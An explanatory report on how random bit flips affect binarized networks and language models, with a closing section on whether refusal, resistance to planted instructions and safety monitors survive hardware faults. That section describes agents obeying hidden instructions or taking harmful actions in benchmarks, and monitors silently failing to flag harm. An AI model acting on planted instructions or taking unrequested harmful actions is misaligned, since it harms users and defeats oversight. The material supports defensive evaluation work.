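If the margin explains tolerance, it should be possible to predict how well a network will cope without flipping any bits. Buschjäger, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Explainable Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks*, proposed a measure for this. For a neuron with sum h and threshold s, it is:

T = |h − s − ½|

The ½ avoids ties. Since each flip moves the sum by 2, changing the output takes at least ⌊T/2⌋ + 1 flips, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With a threshold of zero, a neuron with a sum of 50 keeps the same output after any 24 flips, and one with a sum of 6 does so after any two. In the first layer the inputs are pixel values, so a flip can move the sum by much more than 2, and the measure divides the margin by the largest possible input.

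This worst-case count assumes that every flip pushes the sum towards the threshold, but random flips partly cancel. At an error rate of 1 percent, the neuron with a sum of 6 has about ten flips, far more than the two it is guaranteed to tolerate, yet it keeps its sign about 82 percent of the time.

The researchers score a whole network by choosing a cut-off, such as 32, and calculating how often T reaches it across all neurons and test images. They compared networks trained with different rates of bit flips. Higher scores went with better accuracy under errors for a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They found no such relationship for a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, and suspect this is because one flip in a convolutional network's sliding grids of weights causes errors all over the image.

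*Bit Error Tolerance Metrics for Binarized Neural Networks* (Buschjäger, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a later study that used slightly different networks, did find the relationship in all three cases. The researchers also added a second measure. They flipped the output of one neuron at a time, recorded the relative loss of accuracy, and calculated the variance of these losses. A low variance means that the network does not depend heavily on a few neurons.

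The measure that explained the tolerance depended on the network's size. In a fully connected network with eight neurons in each hidden layer, training with 20 percent of the weights flipped reduced the variance from 0.0128 to 0.0015, so the work was spread more evenly across the network. With 128 neurons per layer, training with flips raised the variance but enlarged the margins. The share of cases whose margin reached the cut-off, averaged over six cut-offs from 2 to 64, rose from 50 to 65 percent with a training error rate of 30 percent. Neither measure explained the tolerance of a network with 16 neurons per layer trained at a 1 percent error rate.

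### Training for larger margins

These are correlations, and a stronger test is to enlarge the margins and see whether tolerance improves. Buschjäger and colleagues (2020) tried this by penalizing every neuron whose margin was below a chosen value. The margins grew, but accuracy fell at every error rate, including zero. They think the mistake was to treat all neurons alike, since a robust later layer can make up for a fragile earlier one.

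A flipped neuron does harm only if it changes the network's answer. Buschjäger, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Margin-Maximization in Binarized Neural Networks for Optimizing Bit Error Tolerance*, therefore focused on the margin in the last layer, the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. A flipped weight in that layer moves one score by 2, so if the gap is 40, 19 such flips cannot change the answer. This guarantee does not cover flips in earlier layers, because a wrong signal from an earlier neuron feeds into every class score and can change the gap by 4.

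Ordinary training uses cross-entropy loss, which decreases as the network gives the correct class a higher probability but sets no target for the gap between that class and the others. The new training method penalises the network whenever the correct class scores below b or any other class scores above −b. The researchers tried various powers of two for b and kept the best.

Although trained without bit flips, the resulting networks were generally more accurate than networks trained with them when tested at bit error rates of up to 10 percent on Fashion-MNIST and 5 percent on CIFAR-10. Combining the two methods worked better still. On Fashion-MNIST, the combination raised the bit error rate at which accuracy began to fall steeply from 5 percent to 20 percent for the fully connected network and 15 percent for the convolutional one, but slightly reduced accuracy without errors. On CIFAR-10,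 the gain was smaller and the loss of accuracy was larger.

The method does not carry over to networks with more bits per weight. When Yayla and Kumar applied it to 2-, 4- and 8-bit networks, accuracy dropped substantially and training often failed. They do not know why, but they suspect the ReLU activations and the larger number of possible values for each weight.

Their alternative keeps cross-entropy loss but subtracts a fixed amount m from the correct class's score during training, so the correct class has to outscore the others by a wider margin. Because cross-entropy depends only on differences between scores, a network could otherwise achieve this just by scaling up all its scores. The method therefore maps every score smoothly into a range from −100 to 100, which makes m a fixed share of that range. An m of 32, for example, corresponds to a gap of 16 percent of the range.

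For a 4-bit network on Fashion-MNIST, this raised accuracy by about 15 percent at a bit error rate of 1 percent. The average gap between the top two scores was about 20 times as large as with ordinary training. Binarized networks also tolerated more errors, and their gap was about 30 times as large on Fashion-MNIST and 60 times as large on a set of house-number photographs. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the gap in 4-bit networks only tripled, and they tolerated fewer errors. Gains were also smaller with 8-bit weights.

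The experiments support the margin explanation, but they show that the important margin is the one at the output. They also show that tolerance depends partly on training, so two networks with the same one-bit format can differ greatly in how many flips they withstand.

### Floating-point values in binarized networks

The error formula for binary weights applies only to a network's binary parts. *ZOBNN* (Ghavami, Shahidzadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested FracBNN, an image classifier that binarizes most of its convolutional layers but keeps floating-point numbers in its first and last layers and in batch normalization. FracBNN held its accuracy at an error rate of 0.001 percent, where a floating-point version was already failing. At 0.01 percent, its accuracy deviated from normal by 50 percent.

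The researchers then injected faults into one kind of layer at a time. Accuracy fell least when the faults were in the binarized convolutional layers, although these take up most of the memory. The layers with floating-point parameters began to fail at lower error rates. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the difference appears within a single network. A few unprotected floating-point numbers can therefore cancel much of the benefit of one-bit weights.

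At an error rate of 0.01 percent, converting those numbers to integers with a limited range improved accuracy by up to 25 percent for FracBNN and up to 32 percent for DoReFa-Net, another binarized network. Networks with integer thresholds, like those of Hirtzlin and colleagues, avoid the most extreme failures without conversion.

### Correlated faults and close decisions

The formula also assumes that flips are independent, which is why the errors in a sum partly cancel. If a fault instead inverts all 1,024 weights of one neuron in every hundred, the bit error rate is still 1 percent, but each affected neuron's sum changes sign, whether from 6 to −6 or from 50 to −50. A large margin doesn't protect that neuron, so only the other neurons can compensate for the error.

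Real faults can fall between these extremes. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* notes that low-voltage errors are typically close to independent, but on some chips they may line up along memory rows or columns. Bacellar and colleagues note that correlated faults add terms to their formulas and make a large shared error more likely. They expect low precision and sparsity to help even then, as long as the faults stay local, but they did not test this.

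In *Fault Injection in Native Logic-in-Memory Computation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Staudigl, Fetz and colleagues (2023) simulated structured faults in binarized networks that run inside memory. Bits stuck at one value did more damage than random flips in every layer of a digit classifier and in a set of larger ImageNet networks, even though a stuck bit is often right by chance. One plausible reason is that stuck bits can push many results in the same direction, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. Whole faulty columns did more harm than whole faulty rows, because that hardware runs its operations in parallel along the columns.

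Close decisions remain at risk even when flips are independent, as Jebali and colleagues saw on their chip. The 18 percent in the example above is an average over many random fault patterns, whereas a device with lasting faults has only one pattern.

All of these margins are for classifiers, which choose once from a fixed list of classes. Yayla and Kumar point out that their method does not extend directly to generative models. When the output is a sequence, such as a sentence, there is no single gap between a right and a wrong answer, and the definition of a margin depends on how one compares whole sequences.

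## Random bit flips in language models

Most language models store each weight in 16, 8 or 4 bits, whereas binarized networks use one. Researchers also tend to test language models with one fault at a time, while the studies of binarized networks flipped a fixed share of all the bits. Experiments on language models show how much each of these differences matters.

### One faulty weight

Sun and colleagues injected more than 13 million faults into language models, using about 4,800 hours of GPU time. Each run contained one fault at a random position in the model's large weight matrices. To simulate a memory fault, they flipped two random bits of one weight, kept the weight corrupted while the model answered, and then restored it. To simulate a computational fault, they flipped one or two bits of a single intermediate result.

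The main experiments used three open models with seven or eight billion weights each: Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. Five of the nine datasets were multiple-choice tests. The other four required the model to write something, such as a translation, a summary or the solution to a mathematics problem.

On average, across all models, tasks and types of fault, performance fell by 2.28 percent of its normal value. Memory faults did more harm than computational ones. In the worst case, memory faults reduced Qwen2.5-7B's performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by 13.09 percent. Falcon3-7B lost 9.36 percent on the same test.

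Multiple-choice scores fell by 1.65 percent on average, and scores on written answers fell by 3.2 percent. In a multiple-choice test, the model scores every option and the highest-scoring one becomes its answer, so the right option often stays ahead after a small disturbance. A written answer lacks this protection because each token depends on the ones before it. In one example, a fault changed a plus sign to a minus sign in the second step of a solution, and the model carried the mistake through to a wrong result.

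Faults did more damage when Sun and colleagues told the models to give only the final number instead of writing out their reasoning, because the models could no longer recover from a wrong token.

The researchers found similar losses across versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, but they injected one fault per run regardless of model size. At a fixed bit error rate, the largest version would contain about 21 times as many wrong bits as the smallest, so it would be at greater risk if each fault were equally dangerous in both.

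### The top exponent bit

Most of the damage comes from one of the 16 bits, the top exponent bit. When Sun and colleagues grouped the wrong answers by the highest bit flipped, this bit accounted for the largest share in every case. Flips confined to the fraction bits never produced garbled text. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they flipped single bits in the calculations of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. Its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from its normal 84 percent to about 63 percent when the fault hit the top exponent bit, but stayed above 80 percent for every other position.

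*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) compares the errors caused by flipping different bits of a weight. Flipping one fraction bit changes the weight by at most half its size, flipping all of them changes it by less than its full size, and flipping the sign bit changes it by twice its size. These errors are bounded, but an exponent error may not be. Any weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit multiplies the weight by 65,536 in float16 and by about 3 × 10³⁸ in bfloat16.

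This also explains why the two 16-bit formats behave differently. Sun and colleagues found that bfloat16 was the most fragile floating-point format and float16 the most robust, with the 32-bit format in between. Huang and colleagues found the same order, with quantized integers more robust than all three.

When two random bits flip in a 16-bit weight, the top exponent bit is among them one time in eight (12.5 percent). That is close to Qwen2.5-7B's 13.09 percent loss on mathematics and to the 13.28 percent of outputs that Sun and colleagues found garbled under memory faults. These figures are consistent with about one fault in eight ruining the answer and the others doing almost nothing. Falcon3-7B's smaller loss suggests that some models survive some flips of the top exponent bit.

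Huang and colleagues' results on Phi-3.5-mini are also consistent with this. The intact model averaged 65.5 percent accuracy across 13 tasks. Flipping one bit in a weight lowered the average to 64.0 percent, and flipping two bits in the same weight lowered it to 61.9 percent. A second flip doubles the chance of hitting the top exponent bit, and the accuracy loss a little more than doubled.

Integer weights have no exponent. Sun and colleagues again flipped two bits of one weight, this time in 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and both versions kept nearly 100 percent of their normal performance on four multiple-choice tests. An ordinary quantized model therefore already has most of the protection against a single fault that one-bit weights offer.

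### How an error spreads

Sun and colleagues traced how errors in weights and errors in intermediate results spread through a transformer. The activations in each layer form a table with one row per token and one column per feature. A wrong weight corrupts a whole column, because the model uses that weight for every token, and the next layer then spreads the error across the entire table. A wrong intermediate result at first affects only one token's row, and the next normalization step, which rescales the values, often shrinks the error before it can spread.

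Huang and colleagues studied where and when a single-bit fault does the most harm by injecting faults into Phi-3.5-mini, a DeepSeek model and Google's Gemma, all running in float16. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and up to 5.01 on written tasks. The 5.01-point drop came from a programming test, where the share of correct programs fell from 42.4 to 37.4 percent, a relative loss of about 12 percent.

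The harm a fault does depends on when it occurs, because a language model works in stages. It first processes the whole prompt and stores a working record of the conversation, called the key-value cache. It then generates its answer one token at a time. In multiple-choice tests the first token is usually the answer, so a computational fault did the most harm while the model was generating that token and almost none afterwards. In longer answers, errors in early tokens were harder to recover from than errors in later ones.

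Faults do far more harm at some tokens than at others. For one mathematics problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step of the answer. At most steps the model still almost always reached the right result, but at two of them its accuracy fell by up to 10 percent. They suspect that these steps produce the numbers used in the calculation. An average over all steps would hide these drops in accuracy.

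A model's later blocks can also dampen errors from earlier ones. On a science test, faults in any of the first 29 of Phi-3.5-mini's 32 blocks left accuracy between 81.3 and 82.2 percent, while faults in the last three, where few or no blocks remain to dampen the error, lowered it to about 80 percent.

Within the final block, the matrix that compresses the signal at the end of the feed-forward step was the most fragile, and the matrix that expands the signal was the most robust. Huang and colleagues reason that expansion spreads an error over more values, while compression concentrates it. Gao and colleagues found the reverse in binary-weight versions of BERT, where the expanding matrix was the weak point. The two studies used different number formats, and one disturbed calculations while the other flipped stored weights. A list of the sensitive parts of one kind of model is therefore an unreliable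 guide to another.

Results also differ for mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Sun and colleagues found such a model slightly more fragile than an ordinary one on multiple-choice questions but more robust when writing. Huang and colleagues found theirs clearly more robust to memory faults on multiple-choice questions, because most faults landed in sub-networks that were not in use. Both groups identify the router, the small component that picks the sub-networks, as a weak point. When Sun and colleagues put faults only in the router, the choice of sub-networks changed in 78.6 percent of runs.

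### Distorted and subtly wrong answers

Sun and colleagues sort the wrong answers into two types. Distorted answers contain repeated or meaningless tokens, so any reader can see that something has gone wrong. Subtly wrong answers read normally but contain false information or a mistaken step.

On the mathematics problems, most wrong answers were subtle, except for Qwen2.5-7B under memory faults, where most were distorted. Computational faults distorted the text in only about 1 percent of outputs. Some of the subtle errors may not have come from the faults, since the researchers compared each answer with the correct one and the intact models also make mistakes.

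The type of error also changes as faults become more frequent. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in stored weights at rates from one in a trillion to one in 10,000. They tested reasoning models on competition mathematics and a wider group of models on programming, with ten trials at each setting. They sorted the wrong answers into four types:

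- logical corruption, where the text is fluent but the reasoning contradicts itself, loops or goes wrong
- language drift, where the model mixes languages, for example English and Chinese
- premature termination, where the model stops before finishing
- token corruption, where the output is a string of malformed or meaningless tokens

In mathematics, logical corruption dominated at the lowest error rates. Language drift and premature termination appeared as the rate rose, and token corruption dominated at the highest rates. The change was more abrupt in programming, where logical corruption dominated up to a rate of one in a billion and every wrong answer beyond that was token corruption.

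At a bit-flip rate of one in a trillion, a 16-bit model with seven billion weights has on average about 0.1 wrong bits, so most trials would contain no fault. Many of the logical errors at the lowest rates are probably the models' ordinary mistakes on hard problems. The collapse into meaningless tokens at higher rates is much stronger evidence of harm from bit flips, because intact models rarely produce such output.

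Wen and colleagues also injected errors into one component at a time. The attention and feed-forward parts broke down at error rates between one in 10 billion and one in 100 million, while the embedding table, which turns each input token into a list of numbers, kept working at higher rates. This is partly because the feed-forward parts typically hold more than 60 percent of the weights, so they receive more flips at the same rate, and because a model reads only the embedding rows for the tokens in the text.

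People who rely on visible breakdown as a warning can miss subtle errors. They will usually restart the system or reload its weights after a garbled answer, but they have no reason to do so after a wrong answer that reads fluently.

### Comparing the error rates

The single-fault studies and the studies of binarized networks test very different bit error rates. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights contains 112 billion bits, so two wrong bits give an error rate of about 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹. The rate of 0.001, at which several binarized image classifiers lost almost no accuracy, is about 56 million times higher.

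At a bit-flip rate of 0.001, the same language model would contain 112 million wrong bits, about 7 million of them in top exponent positions. Tolerance therefore cannot be compared by setting an average loss of 2.28 percent from one fault against a loss of 0.2 points from thousands of flips in a binarized network.

Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and activations of two bfloat16 language models and of ResNet-50, an image classifier, running 100 trials at each error rate. Llama-3.1-8B, the larger language model, performed noticeably worse with one wrong bit in 10 billion. At one in a billion, it did no better than guessing on a four-way multiple-choice test in any trial. ResNet-50's performance was essentially unchanged at that rate, and most of its runs did not fail until the rate reached one in 10 million.

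Ko and colleagues suggest that transformers are more fragile because they amplify a corrupted value and carry it from layer to layer. The number of weights alone could explain much of the gap. Llama-3.1-8B has eight billion weights, each with one top exponent bit. An average of 0.8 of these bits are wrong at one error in 10 billion bits, and eight are wrong at one in a billion. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so it averages 2.5 wrong top exponent bits at one error in 10 million bits, the rate at which most of its runs fail. Both networks seem to break down once a few of these bits have flipped.

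A single flip can be enough to reduce a model to near-guessing accuracy. In another test, the researchers flipped only top exponent bits in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Accuracy fell to near-guessing levels in 10 of 100 trials with an average of 1.5 flips per trial, and in one trial with an average of 0.15. Nearly all of these flips landed in activations, which greatly outnumbered the weights over the whole test.

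Flips that miss the exponent are much less harmful. When Ko and colleagues flipped only sign or fraction bits, accuracy held until the rate reached about one in 100,000. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) reports that errors at a rate of 0.001 in only the low-order bits of Llama-3 8B barely changed its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity was 5.363 with the errors and 5.366 without them. This bfloat16 model therefore tolerated the same error rate as the binarized networks as long as its important bits stayed intact. Bit error rate is a poor way to compare number formats unless one also knows how much damage a flip in each bit can do.

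### Average tolerance and rare collapse

Integer weights have no exponent bits, but flipping some of their other bits is still dangerous. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, at a bit error rate of 0.0003, which flips roughly 200,000 bits in a model of that size. They ran 500 trials, each with a different random pattern of errors.

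Most trials ended with a perplexity close to normal, which suggests a robust model. In 26 trials (5.2 percent), however, perplexity rose above 100 and the model became nearly useless. A perplexity above 100 means that the model was, on average, more uncertain about the next token than if it were choosing among 100 equally likely ones. In the worst trial, perplexity reached 6,442.

Liu and Chen then traced the cause of some of the failed trials by splitting the set of flipped bits into smaller and smaller groups, and found single bits that could cause the collapse by themselves. In the cases they traced, all of these bits belonged to weights that multiply the same activation, number 706 in one layer. Its value reached about 6, while most of its neighbours stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. An error in a weight changes the neuron's sum by the error times the activation, so a flip in one of these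 weights changes the sum about 30 times as much as the same flip in a weight that multiplies an activation of 0.2.

Transformers often have a few such outlier activations. To test whether they cause the collapses, Liu and Chen applied a rotation that spreads each large value over many activations. They adjusted the weights to match, so the model's calculation stayed the same apart from rounding. They ran 1,000 trials each on four models, with and without the rotation, at the same error rate of 0.0003.

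Without the rotation, Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4 percent of trials, Qwen2.5-0.5B in 0.2 percent, and Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B in 0.1 percent each. With the rotation, none of the four models failed. This supports the explanation, although 1,000 trials without a failure cannot rule out a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

The two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, both had 8-bit weights and about 15.6 million flipped bits per trial, yet one failed 34 times as often as the other. Number format, size and error rate together are therefore not enough to predict how often a model will collapse.

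Small experiments easily miss failures of this kind. If 5.2 percent of error patterns cause a collapse, five trials have a 77 percent chance of containing none, and ten trials have a 59 percent chance. Gao and colleagues ran five trials at each error rate in their tests of binary-weight BERT, and Wen and colleagues ran ten. Averages from such tests describe the usual outcome reasonably well but give little information about rare collapses.

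The distinction matters most when faults persist. If each chip keeps the same wrong bits and 3.4 percent of fault patterns make the model collapse, about 34 devices in 1,000 run a broken model all the time, while the rest appear to work normally. If new faults arise after every restart, every device has the same small chance of failure each time.

At higher bit error rates, 8-bit language models stop working. In *SANAI* (2026), unprotected models scored no better than guessing at every reported rate from 1 to 8 percent. Some image classifiers with one-bit weights lose less than one percentage point of accuracy at a 1 percent error rate. One reason for the difference is that this rate corrupts about 7.7 percent of 8-bit weights but only 1 percent of one-bit weights.

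The table sets these results side by side. The tasks differ, so it shows only roughly where each kind of model runs into trouble.

| Test | Weight format | Bit error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 16-bit | about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 13 percent average loss |
| Ko and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | bfloat16 | 10⁻⁹ | no better than guessing |
| Liu and Chen, OPT-125M, text prediction | 8-bit integer | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | near normal in most trials, collapse in 5.2 percent |
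| *SANAI*, unprotected language models | 8-bit integer | 10⁻² | no better than guessing |
| Hirtzlin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 photographs | one bit | 10⁻² | accuracy falls from 87.6 to 86.9 percent |

### Faults outside the stored numbers

All of these tests change numbers inside the model and assume that the program running it works correctly. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*. They flipped bits in the registers that GPU instructions use while running small versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. Those registers hold memory addresses as well as the model's numbers.

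A single bit flip led to a crash or a wrong output in roughly 15 to 30 percent of runs, depending on the model. Eight flips did so in more than 75 percent of runs. Crashes rose much faster than silent errors, and more than 90 percent of the crashes came from attempts to use an invalid memory address.

The results for silent errors match those for stored weights. Chai and colleagues traced 200 silent errors and found that 178 were numerical errors and 22 came from reading or writing the wrong place in memory. Flips in the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number caused silent errors in 23 to 24 percent of runs on GPT-2 and Llama, compared with less than 1 percent for low-order bits.

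Larger models masked more single faults than smaller ones of the same family. But as faults accumulated, the effect of size depended on the task and the model family, and several larger models lost accuracy faster. Sun and colleagues instead found that size makes no difference, but neither study supports the idea that larger models are reliably safer from faults.

One-bit weights would not prevent crashes of this kind, because the number format does not change the addresses and instructions. A crash at least stops the model, which would keep producing output after a silent error.

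### One-bit language models in 2026

Language models with one-bit or nearly one-bit weights are now available for everyday devices. PrismML, a company founded by researchers from Caltech, released a family called Bonsai on March 31, 2026, according to AI Beat (2026). PrismML's *Announcing 1-bit Bonsai* reports that the largest of the first three models has 8.2 billion weights, takes up 1.15 gigabytes and runs on an iPhone 17 Pro. The model averages 70.5 on the company's set of benchmarks, compared with 79.3 for Qwen3 8B, a 16-bit model of similar size.

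A much larger model followed on July 14. According to *Bonsai 27B*, a page on the release, PrismML made it by compressing Qwen3.6-27B. The one-bit version takes up 3.9 gigabytes and keeps about 90 percent of the original's average benchmark score. Scores drop more for using external tools than for mathematics or programming.

Other models are ternary, so each weight is −1, 0 or +1. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 is the best known, and *Bitnet.cpp* (2025) describes software for running such models on small devices. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026), a paper about errors in exporting ternary models, also mentions BitCPM and models from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. A ternary weight needs at least 1.58 bits, so the effect of a flip depends on how the software packs the weights into memory.

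According to Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B*, many models sold as "2-bit" keep their sensitive parts at 4 to 8 bits. Bonsai applies one-bit weights more widely, to the embeddings, the attention and feed-forward matrices, and the output layer. PrismML's claim that there are "no higher-precision escape hatches" applies to the large weight matrices, not to everything the model stores.

PrismML's documentation for the downloadable model, *Bonsai 27B gguf*, states that every group of 128 weights shares one float16 scaling factor. The normalization parameters also stay at higher precision. During use, the model adds a key-value cache, which PrismML says can run at 4 bits. BitNet also needs a scale for its weights, and one of the references in *Lost in the bf16 Cast* describes two versions, one that stores the scale in bfloat16 and one that uses 32 bits.

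Binary weights have no exponent bits, but their scaling factors do. In Bonsai 27B, each group has 128 one-bit weights and a 16-bit scale, so one stored bit in nine belongs to a scale, and one in 144 is a scale's top exponent bit. Flipping that bit in a scale below 1 multiplies all 128 weights in the group by 65,536.

The model has about 213 million such scales. At a bit error rate of 0.001, around 213,000 of them would have a wrong top exponent bit. At a rate of about 5 in a billion, an average of one would. A 16-bit model of the same size, where every weight has its own exponent, would average one such error at a rate of about 4 in 100 billion. By this count, Bonsai has 128 times fewer of the most dangerous bits. But unless its scales are protected, it is unlikely to withstand the error rates that binarized image classifiers do.

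Outlier activations could be another weakness. Binary-weight language models usually keep their activations at higher precision, so a bit flip in an outlier could do far more harm than one elsewhere.

Nobody appears to have published a test of BitNet or Bonsai under random bit flips. The closest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who studied binary versions of BERT. They kept the scaling factors free of errors and measured how well the models sorted texts into two classes.

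## What it means for refusal and monitoring to survive a fault

Most tests of damaged networks measure whether the answers are still correct. Safety behaviour has to be measured separately, because a loss of accuracy doesn't always make a model dangerous, and a model can become dangerous while staying almost as accurate as before. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) points out that earlier fault studies of language models count wrong or changed outputs, but not how many of the changes are harmful. The agent tests by Rubey and colleagues are an exception.

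A safety behaviour survives a fault if the damaged system handles harmful inputs about as safely as the intact one and still treats harmless inputs normally. Without the second condition, a system that had stopped working would count as safe.

### Four behaviours and their scores

| Behaviour | What counts as a failure | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model carries out a user's harmful request | Attack success rate, based on refusal keywords or a model judge |
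| Resistance to planted instructions | The agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, email or other data | Attack success rate, based on what the agent did |
| Avoiding harmful actions | The agent does harm although nobody asked it to | Share of runs with a harmful action |
| Monitoring | The monitor lets a harmful item through | Detection rate and false-alarm rate |

These behaviours can fail separately. A model might refuse to write a phishing email for its user but follow an instruction on a web page to forward the user's files.

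For refusal, the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model carries out. The easiest way to estimate it is to search the answers for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count every answer without one as a success for the attacker. This method misses refusals in unusual wording. It also counts an answer as a refusal if it opens with an apology and then gives the dangerous instructions.

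A model judge is a second language model that labels each answer as complying with the request or not. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, used a judge with seven billion weights to label answers to harmful requests in 11 categories. They note that the attack success rate depends on the requests, the judge and how the tested model picks its tokens. They also cite audits that found judge errors when the tested model or the type of attack changed. A bit flip also changes the tested model, so a judge that is reliable on the intact model may be less reliable on the damaged one.

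The researchers also developed a score that doesn't require the models to generate answers. They average a well-behaved model's activations over harmful requests, subtract its average over harmless ones, and call the result a refusal direction. The score measures how closely the activations of related models align with this direction when those models read harmful requests. Across 18 model variants, the score had a correlation of 0.934 with refusal behaviour, but the two measures ranked 26 of the 153 pairs of variants in opposite orders. One Gemma variant aligned less closely than the official model on direct harmful requests but complied with only 7.6 percent of the test requests, compared with 23.0 percent for the official model. The score uses activations from before the model starts writing, so it would miss a fault that takes effect only during the answer.

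Rubey and colleagues measured resistance to malicious instructions with AgentDojo, a set of tool-use tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions in some of the data. They compared intact and damaged runs only where the agent received the planted instructions and completed the user's task correctly in both. This prevents an agent from being counted as safe because it is too damaged to do anything. But it leaves out any run in which the damaged agent obeyed the attacker and failed the user's task.

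For harmful actions, they used the Agentic Misalignment benchmark, which has two scores. One records whether the agent took a harmful action, and the other uses a classifier to assess its behaviour. Even without a fault, the two scores differed for Qwen3.6-27B, at 33.3 and 38.9 percent. A check for particular actions misses any harm its designers did not anticipate, and classifiers make mistakes.

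Evaluating a monitor requires both its detection rate (or recall), which is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items it flags. Both rates are averages, so a monitor can lose its ability to detect a rare kind of harm while its overall detection rate barely changes.

### Why accuracy hides a failing monitor

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 items, 10 of them harmful. When intact, it catches 9 of the 10 and flags 100 harmless items. After a fault, it catches only 5 but still flags the same 100 harmless items. The table compares the monitor before and after the fault with one that always answers "safe" and one that always answers "harmful".

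| Monitor | Harmful items caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 9 | 100 | 98.99% | 90% |
| Damaged | 5 | 100 | 98.95% | 50% |
| Stuck on "safe" | 0 | 0 | 99.90% | 0% |
| Stuck on "harmful" | 10 | 9,990 | 0.10% | 100% |

The fault reduces detection from 90 to 50 percent but lowers accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points, and the monitor that never flags anything has the highest accuracy in the table.

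Counting alarms doesn't help much either, because the count drops only from 109 to 105, which could easily be ordinary variation. The damage is obvious only on items already known to be harmful. Out of 50 such items, the intact monitor would catch about 45 and the damaged one about 25.

The same problem occurs in object detectors, which locate cars, people and other things in images. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, flipped one random bit each time a detector processed an image. Average precision is a standard score that combines missed objects and false detections over the whole test set. For the detector Faster R-CNN, flips in intermediate results changed this score by less than 0.1 percent on a set of driving images. But 0.7 percent of the images were affected, and these lost a third of their correct detections on average.

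Average precision can also exaggerate the damage. Bit flips in the weights of another detector, YOLOv3, lowered it from 89.4 to 34.4 percent but changed the results for only 3.2 percent of the images. In those images, the detector reported large numbers of nonexistent objects with high confidence.

### Broken systems that look safe

Some faults make a language model repeat a single token until it reaches its length limit. Rubey and colleagues call this a token storm. A model in this state never carries out a harmful request, but it would be odd to call it safe.

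Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and complies with 10. A fault then turns half of each group of answers into gibberish, leaving 45 refusals, 5 harmful answers and 50 unreadable ones. A judge that counts only harmful answers puts the attack success rate at 5 percent, down from 10. A keyword search that counts every answer without a refusal as a success puts it at 55 percent. Among the readable answers the rate is still 10 percent, so the fault has not weakened the model's refusals. Counting refusals, harmful answers and unreadable answers separately avoids both mistakes.

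A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Testing it on harmless requests reveals the failure, because it refuses those too. A monitor stuck on "harmful" has the same defect, and it can end up providing no protection. *Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators may lose trust in a detector that raises too many false alarms and switch it off.

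A monitor stuck on "safe" is more dangerous than one stuck on "unsafe" because its output looks the same as when nothing harmful is happening. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues argue that such a monitor does not always need to repair itself, because a system that detects the damage can switch to a slower backup check. They estimate that circuits that only detect damage take up about half the chip area of circuits that also correct it.

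A fault can also damage a model and its monitor together. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given device. If the failures are independent, both fail on one device in a million. If the two share a memory chip or a power supply, and a single fault there causes both failures, both fail on one device in a thousand. Testing the model and the monitor separately would not distinguish between these cases.

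A monitor that reads the model's internal activations, for example to check them against a refusal direction, receives corrupted inputs when the model's weights are wrong, even if the monitor's own weights are intact. If a model checks its own answers, the same faulty weights produce both the answer and the check.

### How monitors resemble the tested classifiers

A small monitor resembles the binarized image classifiers more than a chat model does. It makes one choice from a short, fixed list, so an error cannot build up over hundreds of tokens, and its decision has a clear margin. A binarized monitor could make its final yes-or-no decision by comparing a count with a threshold, as a neuron does in the chip that Jebali and colleagues built.

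A small monitor also has fewer bits that can go wrong. At a bit error rate of one in a billion, a language model with seven billion 16-bit weights has about 112 wrong bits on average, while a monitor with a million one-bit weights has a one in 1,000 chance of containing any.

But many monitors for language models are not small, and few use one-bit weights. A guard classifier, which flags harmful prompts and answers, is often a language model itself, like the seven-billion-weight judge described above. Such a monitor will probably react to bit flips much as other language models do.

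Small networks can also be less tolerant of bit flips. Hirtzlin and colleagues attribute the tolerance of their large image classifiers to redundancy. Their smaller heart-signal network, which made a yes-or-no decision as a monitor does, was far less tolerant. Any floating-point parameters in a binarized monitor could be another weak point, as they were in the network that Ghavami and colleagues tested layer by layer.

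Harmful items are usually rare, whereas the image tests used classes of similar size. In CIFAR-10, each class makes up a tenth of the test images, so a fault that cut detection of one class from 90 to 50 percent would lower overall accuracy by four points, a hundred times as much as in the monitor example. Stable accuracy is good evidence that an image classifier still recognises all its classes, but weak evidence that a monitor still recognises harm.

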